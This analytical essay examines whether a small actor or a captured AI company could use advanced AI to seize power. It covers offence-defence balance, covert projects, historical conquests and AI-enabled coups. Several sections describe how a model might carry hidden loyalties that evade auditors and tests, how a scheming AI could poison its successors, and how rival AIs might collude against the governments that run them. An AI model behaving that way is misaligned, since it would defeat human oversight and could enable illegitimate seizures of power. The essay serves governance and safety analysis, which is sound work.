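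Some attacks fail however clever the attacker is. A comment on *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Most people assumed this was impossible until it was invented in the 1970s. It gave defenders a huge advantage, and far less of the economy would be online without it. If the underlying mathematics is sound, an AI a thousand times better at guessing keys would still have almost no chance of guessing one. But it could trick someone into revealing the key, and it might find a flaw in the mathematics that people have missed.

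### Attack and defence as AI improves

The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, attackers have often had the advantage because a defender has to protect many weak points and an attacker has to find only one. Copying the attacker's strategy, known as strategy-stealing, doesn't help the defender much here because it doesn't repair the damage from the attack.

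Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that the advantage can shift between attacker and defender as both invest more. In a land invasion, one of their examples, a tiny defending army can't watch the whole border, so an equally tiny attacking army can walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the border, leaving no gap even for the larger attacking force. They expected something similar when attackers and defenders both search software for flaws.

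Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds the same percentage of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender misses.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

As AI improves, it first helps the attacker and then the defender. On these numbers, the danger is greatest in between, when AI can find many flaws but not nearly all of them.

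A small actor would normally find fewer flaws than a company with thousands of times its hardware, but an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and the defender finds 99% of them while the attacker independently finds 10%. The attacker then has about a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed. If both use similar AI, that chance is lower, because they will tend to find the same flaws. If the small actor has a new kind of AI, it may find flaws that no other system looks for.

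Results from 2025 show both attack and defence improving. In August, the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task. At that price, defenders could check most important software many times before releasing it.

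Attackers used AI as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and the attackers got into a few of their targets. Anthropic noticed because the hackers were using its service. Nobody could notice an attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private server until the attack reached its target.

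The break-in at Hugging Face is more worrying for defenders because the agents behind it acted without orders, but it didn't give those agents control of OpenAI or any government.

Repairing a flaw also takes longer than finding it. A company can write a fix in minutes, but hospitals and power stations may take months to install it, because they have to test it first or can't switch their machines off. If AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, attackers benefit from the whole delay. This delay may matter more than the number of flaws each side finds.

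In biology, defenders are worse off in some ways, because a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine doesn't. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for parts of dangerous organisms or toxins, which can stop some attacks earlier. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. After the researchers helped improve the software, it caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. These were computer tests, and nobody made the toxins.

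If each design had the same independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who ordered 50 different designs would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one through, but the other orders would set off dozens of alarms. Attackers who need laboratories and suppliers risk exposure each time they try, so defenders have more chances to stop them than to stop someone searching for a software flaw on a private computer, who can fail a million times without anyone knowing.

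### Cheap weapons

Even a defender with a huge budget can't protect everything if attacks are cheap enough. Suppose an attack costs $10 million, and protecting one target against it costs $1 billion. A large state can easily afford that. But if there are 1,000 possible targets and the state doesn't know which one the attacker will choose, protecting them all costs $1 trillion, roughly the annual budget of the American armed forces.

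AI could also make it cheaper to invent new weapons. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of half a dozen experts might spend about a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code. They say AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, the AI's ideas would be worth trying even if each were a million times less likely to work. This applies only to problems where a computer can check the answer with little computing, so it applies much better to breaking codes than to designing plagues. A state could search far more widely than a small actor, but to defend itself it would have to find every dangerous idea that the small actor might find.

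In November 2025, Generous and colleagues thought that AI had not yet enabled small groups to seriously threaten the survival of a nation or society, but they warned that this might only reflect the current state of the technology. They had already seen small groups use AI for persuasion and convincing fake videos, and there were early signs that it could help create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

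The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what expert help might change. In the 1990s it had ample money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax failed, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a dozen people. The sarin was impure, and a better batch could have killed many more. An AI that corrected these mistakes would have made the cult much deadlier, but it would not have helped the cult govern Japan.

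Much larger attacks can also fail to make a country surrender. In October 2022, Russian missiles and drones destroyed about 30% of Ukraine's power stations in just over a week, by the Ukrainian government's count, but Ukraine kept fighting. An attacker who wants obedience has to convince people that they will be safe if they surrender and that nobody else will attack them, which is hard for three people or an AI that nobody has reason to trust.

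Cheap weapons that help a small actor bring down a state also make it harder for that actor to rule afterwards. It would have to defend its own data centres, supply lines and officials. If anyone with $10 million can destroy a target that costs $1 billion to protect, the new ruler has the same problem as the governments it replaced, and probably far more enemies. To be safe, it would have to stop everyone else from getting such weapons, which would require inspectors, police or machines all over the world.

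### Finding and stopping a hidden project

States can act before an attack. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If a state saw a rival nearing a dangerous lead, it could spy on the project, disrupt it through insiders or cyberattacks, and eventually bomb its data centres. Every state would expect its rivals to do this, so none would gain by trying to race ahead.

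For the threat to work, a state must know that the project exists, judge how far it has got, and be able to reach it. That is plausible for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of processors, because its buildings are visible from space, it uses as much electricity as a city, and thousands of people know about it. It is less plausible for the ten H100s that Byrnes has in mind, which would fit in a spare room.

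Searching for such projects would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 groups own or rent a small AI server, and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 99% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones would still flag about 1,000 harmless groups. A government could investigate that many groups, but it could hardly bomb them all. It would have to rely on searches, court orders and help from other countries, all of which take time.

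Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend other measures against terrorists and similar groups, mainly keeping advanced chips and model weights from them and making models refuse dangerous requests. These measures are better suited than threats to stopping small actors. But Generous and colleagues point out that model safeguards are easy to break and that no government can control what other countries release. Chip controls would make it harder for a small actor to grow, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it from starting.

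Threats also fail against an attacker that nobody can identify, and Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make attacks harder to trace. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but a disease with a long incubation period could spread for weeks before anyone noticed it. Generous and colleagues also doubt that deterrence makes sense against an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and find its own computing power. Such an AI might not be deterred by prison, sanctions or the loss of any particular building.

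They suggest that governments study rogue AI on isolated machines, prepare special teams and place equipment where it might be needed. They also warn that developers are now training AI on public descriptions of how people would detect and stop it, which could help a rogue AI anticipate those methods. To surprise it, defenders would have to keep some of their methods out of its training data.

Defenders' greater resources help much more once they have found the small actor. The companies that rent it processors can switch them off, and it also depends on others for its bank accounts and internet connections. An AI spread over thousands of hijacked machines would be harder to remove, though those machines would be less useful for research. The defenders' main problem is therefore finding the small actor early enough.

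If states threaten to sabotage one another's efforts to build better AI, they could even help the small actor, because the largest projects would slow down while a hidden one continued. The states would keep their data centres and could restart quickly, but they might first have to agree that the danger was real and that none of them was using it as an excuse to resume development.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

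Small forces have beaten far larger opponents. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that three conquests in the early 16th century show how an AI might take over with only a modest advantage in technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro used 168 men to capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose empire had perhaps ten million people. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa and Malacca, with a small fleet and at most a few thousand men.

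The conquerors had steel, horses, guns and better ships, but their opponents could have overwhelmed them by numbers alone. Kokotajlo thought experience and cunning also mattered a lot. The Spaniards knew from earlier conquests how to exploit local rivalries and take a ruler hostage, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met such people. An AI that understood its opponents far better than they understood it could have a similar advantage.

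One reply is that the few hundred Spaniards had a great deal of local help. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that already hated the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and found allies among the losing side and among peoples the Incas had conquered. The conquests still show that a small force can defeat a much larger power, but with the help of allies. An AI might likewise persuade one state to fight another, and it would then need far fewer resources of its own. But that state would have AI systems too, and could ask them whether it was being used.

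Disease also accounted for much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor, before the final siege. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro came, and the fight over his succession caused the civil war. Neither conqueror planned these epidemics, but a small actor with a biological weapon could start one deliberately. Afonso is Kokotajlo's strongest case on this point, because the people he fought had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese.

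Afonso's conquests were more limited, however. He took ports and controlled sea routes but left the large inland states alone, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513. He was also an officer of the Portuguese Crown, which sent new ships and men every year. Cortés had less support at first, and had even disobeyed the governor who sent him. But he took over most of a second Spanish force that came to arrest him, and more ships brought him horses, weapons and gunpowder. All three men could lose a battle and get more supplies from a larger society behind them. A small team or an escaped AI would have no such support unless it had won over a state or a company.

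Cortés and Pizarro did not keep what they had won. Cortés lost the government of Mexico to royal officials within a few years. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Lasting power in both Mexico and Peru went to the Spanish Crown, which had more soldiers, ships and officials than any of the men who had conquered in its name.

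## Could a small group seize the larger system instead?

A small group that took over an organisation as powerful as the Spanish Crown would not have to build a rival to it, and the same is true of a leading AI company. Three people with eight rented processors need enormous gains in software to compete with such a company, but whoever controls it has all its processors from the first day. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, as estimated earlier, an executive who secretly used 1% of its capacity would have about 200,000, which is 600 times as many as the three people's server could run.

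A small group trying to seize the larger system wouldn't have to overtake the larger side's AI, because it would be using that AI. The group would have to make the system obey it, and then make a country obey it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways one person or a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. All three require AI that is better than top human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and strategy. Two also require governments and armed forces to have handed much of their work to AI.

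### Why a minority can succeed

In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson explains ordinary coups with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. A few units can therefore succeed if everyone believes they already have, even if most soldiers would prefer the old government. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

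Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A new ruler also needs the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent. Advanced AI could weaken both checks by replacing the soldiers who would refuse orders and the workers who would go on strike.

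### AI workers loyal to one leader

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and all obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's support. A head of state is in the best position to bring this about, followed by senior military officers. A president who is also commander-in-chief has much less to hide than a company executive would, because the president can argue openly that military AI should follow presidential orders, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow it.

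This route requires robots or drones that can replace soldiers, an army that has deployed many of them, and software that puts the leader's orders above the law. The main safeguards are training military AI to refuse illegal orders and dividing command so that no single person controls enough systems for a coup. For example, large operations could require approval from several officers, and people could keep a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

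Refusing illegal orders is hard for an AI when the authorities disagree about what is legal, as they may in a constitutional crisis. An AI that always deferred to one court or committee would let that body stage a coup. Forethought also worries that a war or the threat of one could push an army to deploy its AI systems before anyone had settled the rules for refusing orders.

### Hidden loyalties

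If an army buys AI from a company, an executive there could control that AI through a hidden loyalty. The AI would behave normally until the executive gave it an order. Executives at leading AI companies are the best placed to arrange this, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also try. Once AI does most of a company's research, an executive could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors long before any of them reached the army.

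A plot to seize the larger system is more likely to stay secret if fewer people are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who helps has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. With 100 helpers, the plot would stay secret about once in 38,000 attempts, but with three it would stay secret 73% of the time. Replacing staff with AI is so dangerous here because it leaves fewer people who could report the plot.

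In experiments, researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, but in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. Davidson wrote that an executive might get caught if employees or customers ran unexpected tests, if records of the training survived, or if someone found a better test years later and tried it on a stored copy of the model. The executive's AI would also have to build the same loyalty into hundreds of specialised military systems without contractors or the army noticing, because no single general model would directly control every weapon.

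Independent auditors could stop this if they could examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies can also divide the work, so that the team shaping a model's goals can't see the tests another team will use. But auditors with much weaker AI than the company's might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Buying from several companies would help, though according to Davidson the other companies' systems would have to resist a coup, since doing nothing would make it easier.

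Filan suggested that distrust of the AI might also deter plotters, because an executive who had just proved that an AI can hide its loyalty should worry that it was deceiving them too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have better tests than anyone outside and could keep those tests secret from the AI. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the AI faster and further than a cautious company would, so fear of losing control might deter some people. If that fear were justified, the plotters' own AI could take power from them after a successful coup.

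### Exclusive access

The remaining route is for a few people to keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design weapons. This doesn't require the state to use AI. Company executives are well placed because they have access by default, whereas a head of state would first have to take control of a company's work or set up a government project.

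The group would need AI far better than anyone else's, and would have to keep that lead long enough to turn it into power. It might gain power quickly through political strategy or hacking. Building an army would take longer because a small group with good designs would still need factories, although an AI company that already owned factories and robots could convert them. Forethought thinks AI could make a secret military build-up possible by replacing the human workers who might report it.

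Its proposed check is to share access with several independent bodies and record how everyone, including the chief executive, uses the system. Governments would also oversee weapons research and avoid putting all advanced AI work into one project, because that would remove the rivals able to check it.

This conflicts with the defences against small actors. Governments might restrict a dangerous model to keep it from terrorists, but the fewer people who have it, the more easily one of them can misuse it. For hacking ability, Forethought recommends a compromise in which the people who protect important systems get access first and several parties monitor how they use it.

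### A company that governments depend on

AI researcher Ajeya Cotra takes the argument about companies further in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and repair flaws quickly enough, and armies may come to need it too.

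Cotra then considers a sharp acceleration in AI research, which would turn the same lead in months into a much larger lead in ability, as in the earlier calculations. She thinks a company that is a few months ahead around the time AI matches people at AI research would have a good chance of soon having a system vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Neither governments nor other companies' AI could then defend against that system, so a government might have to rely on the company's AI for protection from the company itself.

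The company could use this position by selling the government an AI that was actually loyal to the company's own chief executive. It could also keep its best system private and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces.

Cotra considered trying to keep several companies level with one another, but thought that this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two rules:

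- Companies must sell any model that they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that prevent the chief executive from secretly changing this.

Someone outside the company would have to verify that it followed both rules. The first rule would stop a company from keeping a much better model to itself, but a buyer would still need enormous compute to run as many copies as the company. This rule would also let terrorists and other small actors buy the best AI, unless the company could reliably refuse dangerous requests. The second rule would prevent the most obvious abuses, but some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought's example is building a hidden loyalty into an AI, which existing laws might not forbid.

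The table compares a company in Cotra's position with a lone actor.

| | Leading company | Lone actor with a weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Hundreds of thousands of processors or more | Perhaps eight to a few hundred |
| Staff | Thousands of people, some of whom might refuse or report | A few people, or none |
| Access | Sells AI to governments and large companies | Has to persuade someone or break in |
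| Visibility | Known buildings and customers, but possibly secret models | Hard to find while it stays small |

The company is far easier to find, but its activities need less explanation. It could buy another 100,000 processors without surprising anyone, while the same order from three strangers would attract attention. Outsiders may also know little about its best systems. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting rules either don't properly cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what companies must report.

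### Rivals, employees and the state

Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI research doesn't accelerate sharply, that gap is small enough for a government to use one company's AI to check another's. Her argument therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, and on one company getting through much of it before the others catch up.

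Employees are a strong check for now, because they are closely involved in most of a leading company's research, and an executive would have to hide a secret project from many of them. This check weakens as companies automate more of the work, so protecting employees who report wrongdoing is most useful before that happens.

States also have legal power over AI companies. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic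 Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

The courts limited that power but did not remove it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

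The case shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a leading company without sending anyone to its data centres. But the Pentagon could do without Claude. If Claude had been the only AI able to protect the armed forces, as in Cotra's scenario, removing it would have left them exposed. A head of state planning a coup could also use the same legal powers to help override a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons.

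The judges also disagreed about tampering. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing some military work. Judge Lin found that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems. That finding eases worries about remote control, but a loyalty trained into a model before delivery would work without such access.

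As a last resort, a state can send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare more precise measures with the people who run data centres, such as ways to pause particular AI research projects. These measures work only if officials know what the company is doing and act before its AI can stop them. They don't help if the person planning the coup commands the police.

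### From one country to the world

A successful coup would give its leaders control of one country. Forethought thinks they could effectively control the rest of the world too if rapid AI development had already given that country extreme dominance over all others. Without that dominance, they would face the same rivals and nuclear weapons as any other government.

A small group that seized the larger system would still be much closer to world rule than a team that had built an excellent AI on its own. They would start with a state's factories, soldiers and weapons, so they wouldn't need years to build an economy. They might also keep power longer than Cortés or Pizarro did, because loyal AI could replace the allies and officials who might turn against them.

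### Could an outsider do the same?

An outsider with a weaker AI could try to break into the larger system, or to persuade or bribe the people who control it. Forethought includes foreign adversaries among those who might plant a hidden loyalty in an AI, but considers senior insiders the greatest threat because they already have the necessary access or can demand it.

Persuasion would be easiest where one person makes all the decisions. If an outsider had a 10% chance of persuading any one manager, requiring three managers to agree would reduce the chance of success to one in a thousand, assuming they decided independently. Each failed attempt might also alert the company. The rules that stop a chief executive from acting alone therefore also protect against outsiders.

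Bribery has a different problem. An insider who can hand over control of the world's most powerful AI has little reason to obey the outsider who bribed them. The outsider could easily end up helping the insider take power instead.

An intruder has to break into the system, avoid discovery by the owner's better AI, and keep control after the owner responds. Stealing a copy of the model isn't enough, because the owner keeps the original and the data centre. But even a brief intrusion could do great damage, and it could do more if armies automate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack can disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. An outsider with weaker hacking skills than the defenders would still need to find a serious flaw they had missed, then keep control of the weapons long enough to make a government surrender.

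An AI that the larger side already uses is much better placed to seize the system than any of these outsiders. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with goals of their own could "poison" the development of their successors, which would be a hidden loyalty to an AI's goals rather than a person's. Davidson expects people to be able to plant hidden loyalties before an AI could do so on its own, because a large research effort could train the system to pass each test, while a scheming AI would have to work out how to pass them without help.

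Cotra adds that the AI systems running two rival armies might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed, because developers are likely to train them in similar ways. Those systems would already have the armies' weapons and the larger side's processors, while an AI that escaped to a rented server would give up both.
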